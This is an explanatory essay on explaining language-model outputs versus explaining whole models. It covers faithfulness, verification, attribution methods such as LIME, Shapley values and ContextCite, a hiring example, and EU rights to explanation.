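# Explaining one language model output versus explaining the model, and whether people can verify either

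## Explaining one output and explaining a model

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Organisations also use them to write code, sort documents and screen job applications. The rules a model uses to pick its words form during training on very large amounts of text, rather than being written by a person. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) points out that even the people who build the models mostly cannot say what information a model has kept or where. Researchers in explainability (also called interpretability) try to account for what the models do.

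A rejected job applicant wants to know why the model turned down their application, while an employer or regulator wants to know how it treats applications in general. A true answer for the applicant can be useless to the regulator, and vice versa. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of the field, makes a similar distinction between customers and physicians, who need explanations of single decisions, and scientists and business decision-makers, who mostly want the broader pattern.

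### From prompt to output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of layers that each update every list using the surrounding text. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), current models have from 12 to more than 100 layers. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A program then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation to produce the next token.

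Lemley and Cooper distinguish the trained model, which is fixed and supplies the token probabilities, from the decoding procedure, which chooses a token. Decoding usually involves chance, so the same model may continue "Harry" with "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Low temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the procedure always chooses the most likely one.

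Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate this text token by token, just as they generate the answer, and it becomes part of the input from which they compute the answer.

Another recurring idea is the counterfactual edit, in which an investigator changes something in the prompt and checks whether the output changes too. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Google's model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program that contained a function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. An automated investigator traced the mistake to the parameter names by changing them to a and b and leaving the arithmetic alone, after which the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

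### Two forms of claim

A case-level explanation has the form "on this input, the output was y because of f", where f might be a phrase in the prompt, a step in the chain of thought or some activity inside the network. A model-level explanation has the form "on inputs of kind K, the model does g at rate r", where g can be a visible behaviour or an internal operation. Either kind can be faithful, meaning accurate about what produced the output, or merely plausible, meaning convincing to a reader.

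Researchers call an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the whole model global. Early work on language mostly explained single outputs. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) counted 46 local papers among the 50 it covered.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between causal claims. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) classes "the drought caused the famine" as a claim about particular events (token causation) and "drowsy driving causes crashes" as a claim about kinds of event (type causation). Philosophers disagree over whether the general claim only summarizes particular ones. But someone can accept that drowsy driving causes crashes and still find that a certain drowsy driver crashed because the brakes failed.

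### The job-application example

In an invented example, a company asks a language model to screen 1,000 applications for a bookkeeping job. Each prompt contains the advertisement and one application, and the model answers "advance" or "reject". The temperature is zero, so each application always gets the same answer.

Of the 1,000 applicants, 400 have less than three years' experience, and the model rejects 380 of them. It rejects 60 of the other 600. Investigators then edit the 400 short-experience applications to show five years and change nothing else. Rejections fall from 380 to 40. This supports a true model-level explanation that the model rejects 95 percent of applications with less than three years' experience and would reject 10 percent of them if they showed five years.

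Hale, one of the rejected applicants, has seven years' experience and mentions a career break in the cover letter. When the investigators delete the sentence about the break, the model's answer changes to "advance". So a case-level explanation is also true: the model rejected Hale's application because it mentioned a career break.

The explanation of one rejection does not support a general claim about career breaks. Twenty of the applications mention a career break, and deleting the mention changes a rejection to an "advance" in 6 of them and has no effect on the other 14. Total rejections would fall from 440 to 434. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)*, a long report on general-purpose models, warned early against using an explanation of one behaviour to make assumptions about the whole model. People are still tempted to generalize this way. Sevastjanova and El-Assady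 argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that people who receive a partial explanation fill the gaps from their own understanding of the world.

A general claim about the model may also fail to explain a single output. Experience usually matters a great deal, but it played no part in Hale's rejection. The general claim was about applicants with little experience, which Hale is not, but the same problem arises with an applicant it does cover. Orr has one year's experience and no bookkeeping certificate, and the claim correctly predicts Orr's rejection. Yet the model still rejects Orr if the application shows five years' experience, and accepts Orr with one year if a certificate is added. Experience makes no difference to Orr's result, with or without the certificate.

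A third applicant, Lind, has the same two shortcomings in an application that is weaker elsewhere.

| Applicant | As sent | More experience shown | Career break deleted (Hale) or certificate added (Orr, Lind) | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | reject | reject | advance | advance |
| Orr | reject | reject | advance | advance |
| Lind | reject | reject | reject | advance |

Neither edit alone changes Lind's answer, but it would be odd to conclude that neither shortcoming contributed to it. Philosophers face a related problem with backup causes. The Stanford entry describes a terminally ill patient who dies of a morphine overdose. The disease would have killed her without the overdose, but almost everyone agrees that the overdose was a cause of her death. An edit that changes the output is therefore much stronger evidence that a factor mattered than an unchanged output is that it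 didn't.

Audits of real models show the same separation between individual outputs and overall behavior. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced the White-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. It gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, advancing only the White-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named one in 443. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant racial gap on average, but like every other model in the audit released since 2024, it gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 pairs. Some of those differences may be noise. Lemley and Cooper note that differences in hardware or numerical precision can change which token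 ranks highest, even when the decoding rule involves no randomness.

### Claims that seem to be both

Some explanations offer a general rule as the reason for one output. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method that produces such rules, called anchors. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, one anchor was that people educated no further than high school almost always get the prediction "no", whatever their other details. An anchor's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original case. This is a rate over a class of inputs, so the rule by itself is a claim about the model. Even high precision cannot show that the model gave a particular output because the input satisfied the rule. For example, "under three years' experience, therefore reject" has a precision of 95 percent and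 covers Orr, but it is not why the model rejected Orr.

Would a rule without exceptions do better? *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) holds that anyone who can interpret a model globally can explain a single prediction. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, make the relation exact for classifiers f whose inputs are lists of yes-or-no features. A set of features S is a local sufficient reason for the output on input x if holding those features at their values in x settles the output, whatever values the rest take:

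f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every z.

S is a global sufficient reason if the same holds for every x. Global sufficiency implies local sufficiency by definition. The gap in the invented example arose only because its general claim had a rate below 100 percent.

Even so, a global sufficient reason can contain features that have no effect on a given output. Bassan and colleagues prove that it must include at least one feature from every set of features whose change could flip some individual output. Changing experience alone flips the output for 340 of the invented applications, so the global reason must include experience, even though it makes no difference in Orr's case.

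An average of case-level scores is easier to classify, because it describes the whole pool of applications. If a factor scores 1 for each application where editing it reverses a rejection, and 0 otherwise, then over the 1,000 applications experience averages 0.34 and the career break averages 0.006. Both averages are correct for the pool, but in Hale's case experience scores 0 and the career break scores 1. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work histories, varying the names, pronouns and descriptive wording, and asked several models to estimate a salary. GPT-4o-mini, in the role of a recruiter, estimated $899 more for the male version on average, but for a single résumé either version could get the higher estimate.

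An explanation that holds only for inputs close to the original is the hardest to classify as explaining one output or explaining the model. The best-known example is LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). For a text classifier, LIME makes many copies of the input with words removed, records the model's output on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in the sum indicate which words pushed the model towards its output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin observed that a feature can matter to the model overall but not near a particular input, or the reverse.

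The literature does not agree on how to classify explanations that cover a group of similar inputs. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* counts a "group of nearby instances" as local, whereas *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports a proposal for a middle scope, covering groups such as all the false positives of one class. In form, a LIME explanation is a model-level claim about a very narrow kind of input. It supports a case-level claim to the extent that the weighted sum fits well at the original input. But the explanation does not specify the boundary of K. Ribeiro and colleagues raised this objection to their own method when they introduced anchors, noting that an explanation may be faithful locally but a reader cannot easily tell how far "locally" reaches. For example, if mentioning a career break hurts applications near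 Hale's, a reader may not know whether that includes an application with four years' experience.

### One sampled text, or the probability of producing it

At ordinary sampling temperatures, a model often gives different answers to the same application, though the discussion so far has assumed one fixed answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran the small open model Qwen3-8B 100 times on each of a set of résumé-screening prompts and selected eight whose answers varied. On those eight, the model agreed to interview the candidate in 46 percent of runs on average. The question "Why did the model reject this candidate?" can then be about the text produced in one run, or about why rejection was as likely as it was.

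*Heads or Tails* (2025), a technical note on language models as causal systems, treats a language model as a probability distribution over next tokens together with a sampling function, which uses that distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 to pick a token. Suppose that the company in the invented example raises the temperature, and the model now rejects Hale's application with probability 0.6, or 0.4 if the career break is removed. Suppose also that the sampling function returns "reject" whenever the random number is below the probability of rejection. A number below 0.4 then gives a rejection with or without the career break, while a number between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a rejection only with it. So the career break made the difference in a third of Hale's possible rejections, although it raised the probability of rejection by 20 points in all of them.

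An outside reviewer will rarely know the random number. Longer outputs are even harder to explain, because each token uses a new random number and two runs diverge after the first token on which they differ. It is usually more practical to explain the probability, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they counted mistakes over 30 responses before and after the edit. This is still a case-level explanation, because the mistake rate is measured over repeated runs of one input, not over a class of inputs.

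Setting the temperature to zero hides the problem but doesn't quite solve it. A rejection that was only 51% likely, with "advance" at 49%, then looks the same as one that was 99% likely, and an explanation of the printed word alone doesn't distinguish them. When the model writes a chain of thought, its reasoning may also differ from run to run. Macar and colleagues therefore argue that one chain of thought is not enough to support causal claims, and in their résumé study they generated 500 for every version of every résumé.

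## What counts as a good explanation, and what it means to check one

In the invented hiring example, the model rejected Hale's application because it mentioned a career break. Suppose the company writes to Hale that other candidates had more experience. Hale will probably believe this explanation, because employers often reject people for that reason. But the explanation is false, because experience made no difference in Hale's case.

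*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A program trained to imitate explanations written by people will produce ones that sound right, but nothing guarantees that they match the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A less convincing explanation would have made the judge more cautious.

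An explanation can also be true but unreadable. A developer could in principle print all the arithmetic a language model does to compute its answer. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) does roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions per token, so a person checking one operation a second would need about 500 years for a single token. That printout would be useless to Hale, and a readable summary would have to leave things out. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to go wrong on some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful.

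Faithfulness also differs from simulatability, which is how well someone with the explanation can predict the model's answers to other inputs. Orr could use the rule about experience to predict most of the model's answers to similar applicants, though the rule does not explain Orr's own rejection. Hale's explanation is true but does little to help predict the model's answers to other applications that mention a career break.

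A correct answer does not show that the explanation for it is faithful. A model can get the right answer and misreport how it got there. A wrong answer can also have a faithful explanation. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, were explaining a wrong answer when they traced a false statement about a function to the names of its parameters. Jacovi and Goldberg oppose scoring faithfulness against answers that people have marked as right, because this favours explanations that match what the model should have done.

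### The ground-truth problem

The obvious way to test an explanation is to compare it with the real causes of the output, as a teacher marks an exam against an answer key. Jacovi and Goldberg object that people who understood the model well enough to do this would not need the explanation. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Comparing an explanation with the real causes requires knowing those causes from some other source.
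2. For a trained language model there is usually no such source. Nobody wrote the rules it follows, and asking the model for its reasons only produces another explanation to check.
3. So a reviewer has to work out what else would be true if the explanation were faithful, and then find out whether it is.

The letter to Hale fails this kind of test. If limited experience were the reason, an otherwise identical application with more experience should do better, but it doesn't.

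The second premise has exceptions. Researchers sometimes plant a cause on purpose, for instance by training a model to reject applicants with career breaks, which gives them a partial answer key. They know what they trained the model to do but not how the network does it, and the model may still reject a particular applicant for another reason.

The premise is also too strong for claims about how the model would respond to a different prompt. At temperature zero, a reviewer with access to the model can remove the sentence about the break, run the prompt again, and see that the model advances Hale. Claims about the reasoning inside the model are much harder to check, because outputs are only indirect evidence of that reasoning.

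Testing consequences has its own weakness, because rival explanations can have the same consequences. The model might treat any gap in employment as a risk, or it might penalise Hale's reason for the break, such as caring for a parent. Deleting the whole sentence about the break changes the answer in either case. Changing only the reason could distinguish these two explanations, but it might not rule out others.

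Jacovi and Goldberg point out that some published tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. That assumption would remove this difficulty. They leave open whether it is true, but it is false as a general claim, because one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table, and the two can agree on every product. They also identify the assumption that a model's reasoning is similar whenever it gives similar answers to similar inputs, which would mean that a method is unfaithful if it explains two such answers differently. But Orr and Lind have the same two shortcomings and were both rejected, and adding a certificate changes the result only for Orr, so a faithful method might well have to explain their rejections differently.

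An explanation that passes many tests of this kind warrants more confidence than an untested one, though these tests are better at exposing false explanations than at proving true ones.

### Three things people mean by verification

Someone who reports verifying an explanation may only have read it alongside the prompt and the output, which requires no access to the model. A careful reader can catch an explanation that contradicts itself or quotes a sentence the application doesn't contain. But a reader who finds nothing wrong has shown only that the explanation is plausible. The letter to Hale would pass this check. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to exclude human judgements of quality from tests of faithfulness.

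A reviewer can instead run the model again on changed inputs. In Hale's case, the reviewer would need the same version of the model, the same settings and the company's full prompt, including its instructions and the job advertisement. Hale has only the application and perhaps the advertisement, and pasting them into a public chatbot would test a different system.

If the temperature is above zero, the reviewer also needs enough runs. In the earlier case, the career break raises Hale's probability of rejection from 0.4 to 0.6. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the measured difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.48/n), or about 13 percentage points for 30 runs and 7 points for 100. The reviewer could easily miss the true difference of 20 points with 30 runs, but would probably detect it with 100. To check claims about activity inside the network, the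 reviewer also has to read the activations and often change them. An ordinary chat window or paid connection to a commercial model usually allows neither.

The third activity is comparing an explanation with a planted cause. Someone who controls the model's training or prompt has to plant the cause, record it, and hide the record from whoever produces the explanation. This gives the reviewer a much clearer verdict than rerunning the model can, but the verdict is about a model or prompt that someone altered for the test. A good score is evidence for the method that produced the explanation. Whether it should reassure Hale depends on whether the causes that arise in ordinary training are as easy to find as planted ones. That is hard to establish because nobody has a record of the ordinary causes to compare an explanation with.

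### Checking the answer instead

Many people who read an explanation mainly want to know whether to act on the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show that an explanation can help with this decision without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its answers.

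Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further and argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant for a single decision. They say an explanation helps someone decide whether to follow an AI system's recommendation to the extent that it lets them verify that the recommendation is correct. Their main example is a maze. The system answers that a route to the exit exists and explains this by drawing a line along the route. Finding a route may take an exhaustive search, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the system found it.

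Fok and Weld's standard of success is complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Even a poor system can contribute if people can check its answers. They imagine a system that is right 10 percent of the time at sorting images into 1,000 classes, paired with a person who is right 80 percent of the time. If the explanations let the person recognise every correct answer, the person can accept those and do the rest unaided, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent.

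Fok and Weld collected 29 results from experiments published by 2023. By their classification, the explanations in 24 of these did not let people verify the answer. Most of those explanations showed which features or words had mattered to the system. In 21 of the 24, the people and the system did not achieve complementary performance. They did in the other three, but Fok and Weld found it unclear whether the explanations had helped, because recommendations and confidence scores alone had also been enough to achieve it. The explanations in the remaining five did allow verification, and all five results showed complementary performance.

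This is a striking pattern, but I would not lean on it too heavily as proof.

Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were public. The tasks also differed, which may account for much of the difference in outcomes. The five successes came from mazes and question answering, while many of the failures involved forecasts, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, where nobody can look up the answer. Fok and Weld partly accept this, since they hold that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. They also point out that the same format can work for one question and fail for another. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but can't confirm that a film review is favourable from highlighted phrases, because the rest of the review may point the other way.

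Another objection is that an explanation can help by exposing a bad reason. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has grounds to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld agree that this sometimes works but expect such cases to be rare. Systems often make mistakes for believable reasons, and a diagnosis can be right even when the highlighted reason is wrong. A doctor who rejects the reason still has to make the diagnosis from scratch. In the maze, too, seeing that a line crosses a wall rules out that route but doesn't show that there is no other.

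The argument is also narrower than its conclusion may sound. Fok and Weld exclude debugging and auditing, and they allow that faithful explanations may teach people over time what a system can and can't do. The argument also fits Hale's situation badly, because no equivalent of the line through the maze could prove that "reject" was the correct answer. Even if Hale was a weak candidate, Hale could still object to a rejection based on a career break, and only a faithful explanation would reveal that the break was the reason.

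### What different reviewers need

A recruiter deciding whether to follow the model's advice can often ignore the model's reasons and compare the application with the advertisement. A developer who wants to stop the model penalising career breaks needs a faithful account of the cause, but can accept one that takes a specialist weeks to read. An auditor who asks how the company treats career breaks in general needs rates over many applications, and enough access to rerun the model on applications the auditor chooses. A model acting as reviewer can read far more text than a person, but it also has no known correct explanation to check against, and a plausible account may mislead it too.

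The person affected by a decision needs an explanation that is both faithful and readable, but usually has the least access with which to check it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that explanations should let people detect errors or discrimination and decide whether to complain. In a case that came before the Court of Justice of the European Union, an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had prevented an Austrian woman from getting a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. Information the company later gave her indicated that her credit standing was very good. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to give her the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor and the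 ranges of data that received the same value. The expert added that the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

In its 2025 judgment in that case, C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges said the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may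 see. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in an individual decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include employment, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Article 86 concerns individual decisions, but the Act's duties to document a high-risk system concern the system as a whole. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties for the listed uses, along with the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so its practical force before December 2027 is uncertain.

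## Attribution to parts of the input

Rejected applicants who ask for a reason usually want to know which part of their application counted against them. Attribution methods address this kind of question by assigning a score to each word, sentence or document in the prompt. Software typically shows the scores as highlighting, darker where the score is higher, and the highlighting looks much the same whichever method is used. But the methods define responsibility differently, so a reader can draw a false conclusion from a correct score.

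### Four ways to compute a score

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. An investigator removes one part of the prompt, runs the model again and records how much less likely the original response has become. If the prompt has parts c_1 to c_d and the response is Y, the score of part i is

s_i = log p(Y | all parts) − log p(Y | all parts except c_i).

A score of zero means removing the part made no difference, and a negative score means the response became more likely without it. Deleting the sentence about Hale's career break was a leave-one-out test of that one sentence. Scoring a whole prompt requires an extra run for every part, which takes a lot of computation for long documents. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) therefore studies how many runs are needed to approximate all the scores at once. A reviewer who can run the model can confirm any single score by repeating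 the deletion.

LIME gets its weighted sum from copies with several words removed at once. If z is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain in a copy, LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − w_0 − w·z]².

Here f(z) is the model's output on the copy, w_0 is a constant, and w·z is the sum of the weights of the remaining words. In the factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), D is the copy's distance from the original. The user chooses σ, which sets how fast a copy's influence decreases with distance. The user also limits the number of words with non-zero weights so that people can read the result.

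Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME gave some of the largest weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. No one could have seen this problem from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

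A weighted sum cannot represent every model. If two words matter only in combination, no pair of separate weights fits exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing users the result, and a reviewer can repeat the measurement on fresh copies. The quality of the scores also depends on the number of copies. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, deleted words from film reviews in order of their scores until a small neural network's classification changed. On average, this required deleting 20 percent of the words with scores from 500 copies and 7 percent with scores from 5,000. Leave-one-out scores did about as well as the larger LIME run, while random deletion required removing 68 percent.

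Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine adding the parts of the prompt one at a time and crediting each part with the change in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order of arrival, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

S runs over all sets of the other parts, and v(S) is the model's output when only those parts are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S arrive before part i. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a version called SHAP and proved that Shapley values are the only scores of their kind that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and a starting value.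 An absent part must score zero. If a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that part's score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if a particular formula replaces its usual π(z).

This method takes a lot of computation because twenty sentences have more than a million combinations, so practical versions sample only some of them. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies the idea to units as small as single tokens. One can easily check that the scores add up to the right total, but many wrong sets of scores add up to it too.

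Integrated gradients work on the numbers that represent the input inside the network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one of these numbers changes slightly, and computing it requires access to the model's parameters.

The gradient at the input can mislead on its own. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that raised the output. Their method starts from a baseline x′, such as all zeros, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input x:

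IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

The integrated gradients scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which Shapley values share. Computing them takes only 20 to 300 gradient computations. The two methods can disagree. For the function min(x_1, x_2), with a baseline of zeros and an input of x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to x_1, because x_1 is the smaller number along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. They also argued that only their method satisfies a short list of desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to later counterexamples and proves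 uniqueness from other sets of properties.

### Scores for generated text

All four methods explain a number. A program that sorts film reviews supplies one, namely the probability of "positive", but a chatbot writes paragraphs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, deal with this by holding the original response fixed and asking how likely the model would have been to write it from a different context, meaning the documents supplied with the question. The procedure is:

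1. Make copies of the context, keeping or dropping each sentence with equal chance.
2. For each copy, compute the probability p of the original response and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). Unlike p, this quantity has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to fit.
3. Fit a weighted sum that predicts this quantity from the sentences present, with a penalty (LASSO) that pushes most of the weights to zero.
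4. Use the weights as scores.

The penalty saves many runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The same procedure can explain one sentence of a response if the response before it stays fixed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores in two ways that do not require knowing the true cause. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the response fell. They also used the scores to predict the effects of new random deletions and compared the predicted ranking with the actual one. On question answering and news summaries, with the small models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 copies matched or beat scores based on leave-one-out, gradients, textual similarity and attention (the weights with which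 a model draws on earlier tokens). Attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. An auditor could run both checks on another system if that system reveals the probabilities of text the auditor chooses.

ContextCite looks for text that caused a statement, whereas an ordinary citation points to text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for support may find nothing, but ContextCite should highlight the misread sentence so that a reader can compare it with the false statement. Llama-3-8B judged the correctness of its own answers better when given only the sentences ContextCite scored highest than when given the full context. In tests on documents containing instructions hidden by attackers, the hidden text got the highest score more than 95 percent of the time.

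Many commercial services return only text, without probabilities. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, a method for these services. MExGen has the model respond to each altered prompt and measures how similar the new response is to the original. To limit the number of runs, it first scores large units such as sentences, then splits only the most important into phrases or words and scores those. It can use leave-one-out, a local form of Shapley values, or C-LIME, a variant of LIME. C-LIME removes only a few units at a time and makes about five or ten altered copies of the prompt per unit, while LIME's usual setting is thousands in total.

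Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by deleting up to 20 percent of the text, highest-scoring parts first, and using a single number to summarise how much the output changed. For Llama-3-8B answering questions about a paragraph, that number was 56.4 for C-LIME, 57.0 for local Shapley values, 54.9 for leave-one-out and 38.5 for an existing SHAP tool. They recommend using the model's probabilities where a service supplies them, because scores based on probabilities were the most robust across different versions of the test. When 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of news summaries, 57 percent thought the similarity-based scores explained the summary better and 35 percent chose the probability-based ones. The practitioners could see whether the highlighted text resembled the summary, but not whether the model had used it.

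### When either sentence would do

A visitor asks a model whether a museum opens this Monday. The prompt contains the sentences "The museum opens every day" and "Monday hours are 10 to 4." Suppose the model answers "yes" if it has either sentence and "no" if it has neither. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of 0, because removing one leaves the other in place and the answer stays "yes."

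A's Shapley value is its average credit over the two orders in which A and B can be added. If A is added first, the output goes from 0 to 1 and A gets a credit of 1. If A is added second, the output is already 1 and A gets a credit of 0. The average is 0.5, and the same holds for B.

If A is instead "The museum opens on public holidays" and B is "This Monday is a public holiday," the model needs both to answer "yes". In either order, adding the first sentence contributes 0 and adding the second contributes 1, so the Shapley values are again 0.5 each. But this time removing either sentence changes the answer.

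| | Either sentence is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Does removing A alone change the answer? | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out scores for A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values for A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME weights for A and B, if each deletion halves a copy's influence | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 |

The sentences play interchangeable roles in both versions, so any formula that treats them alike, however clever, must give them equal scores. If it also satisfies completeness, another reasonable property, the scores must add up to 1, which makes them 0.5 and 0.5 in both columns. LIME can give other scores because its weights need not add up to the change in output, but its figures depend on how much distant copies count relative to close ones, a setting that the reader may never see. If all copies counted equally, LIME would also give 0.5 everywhere.

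A part's share of the credit therefore does not predict what would happen if that part were different. Lind's application lacked both experience and a certificate, which is the case in the first column. Either shortcoming was enough for a rejection, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If the company wrote that the missing certificate accounted for half of the decision, Lind might pay for a course and get rejected again. Leave-one-out would mislead Lind in the opposite direction by scoring both shortcomings at zero. The counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice had in mind for credit assessments has to come from rerunning the system on the changed data instead.

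Scores of zero can also mislead methods that build on them. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a rule to leave-one-out for deciding whether a response came from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. If no part of the prompt scores above zero, the rule attributes the response to training. This would be wrong for the first museum prompt, because the model's answer changes to "no" when the sentences are removed.

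Redundancy also appears in measurements. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case with three cooperating AI agents rather than sentences. Their reference scores were 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0, so the first agent got no credit. In *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024) took questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o could not answer without a supporting text and split each text into thirds. For 177 questions, at least one of the thirds was enough for a correct answer. They then masked the words in such a third one fifth at a time. For 28 of the 177 questions, the answer stayed correct whichever fifth was masked.

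How much redundancy matters depends on the text. Leave-one-out came close to the best methods in the MExGen tests, which suggests that redundancy was not a large problem for most of those articles, though an average over hundreds of them could hide many failures. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses scores to decide what to cut from long prompts, found leave-one-out reasonable when computation is limited, but less accurate and less robust than Shapley values. A reviewer who suspects redundancy can remove sentences in pairs, but 98 sentences make 4,753 pairs, and this method would still miss a fact stated three times.

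### What the scores cannot reveal

The museum example uses parts that are either present or absent, but a similar problem arises with quantities such as years of experience. Suppose two invented models rate applicants on experience alone, with a rating of 0 for no experience. The first adds 0.1 for every year, so applicants with seven years get a rating of 0.7. The second adds 0.15 a year up to six years, then subtracts 0.2 for each further year, so they also get 0.7. For these applicants, any complete method with zero years as its baseline gives experience a score of 0.7 in both models, even though an eighth year would raise the first rating to 0.8 and lower the second to 0.5.

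*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) generalises this kind of example. Its result covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The result assumes a class of models rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther off, as neural networks easily can. It applies to questions about behaviour near the input when the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood.

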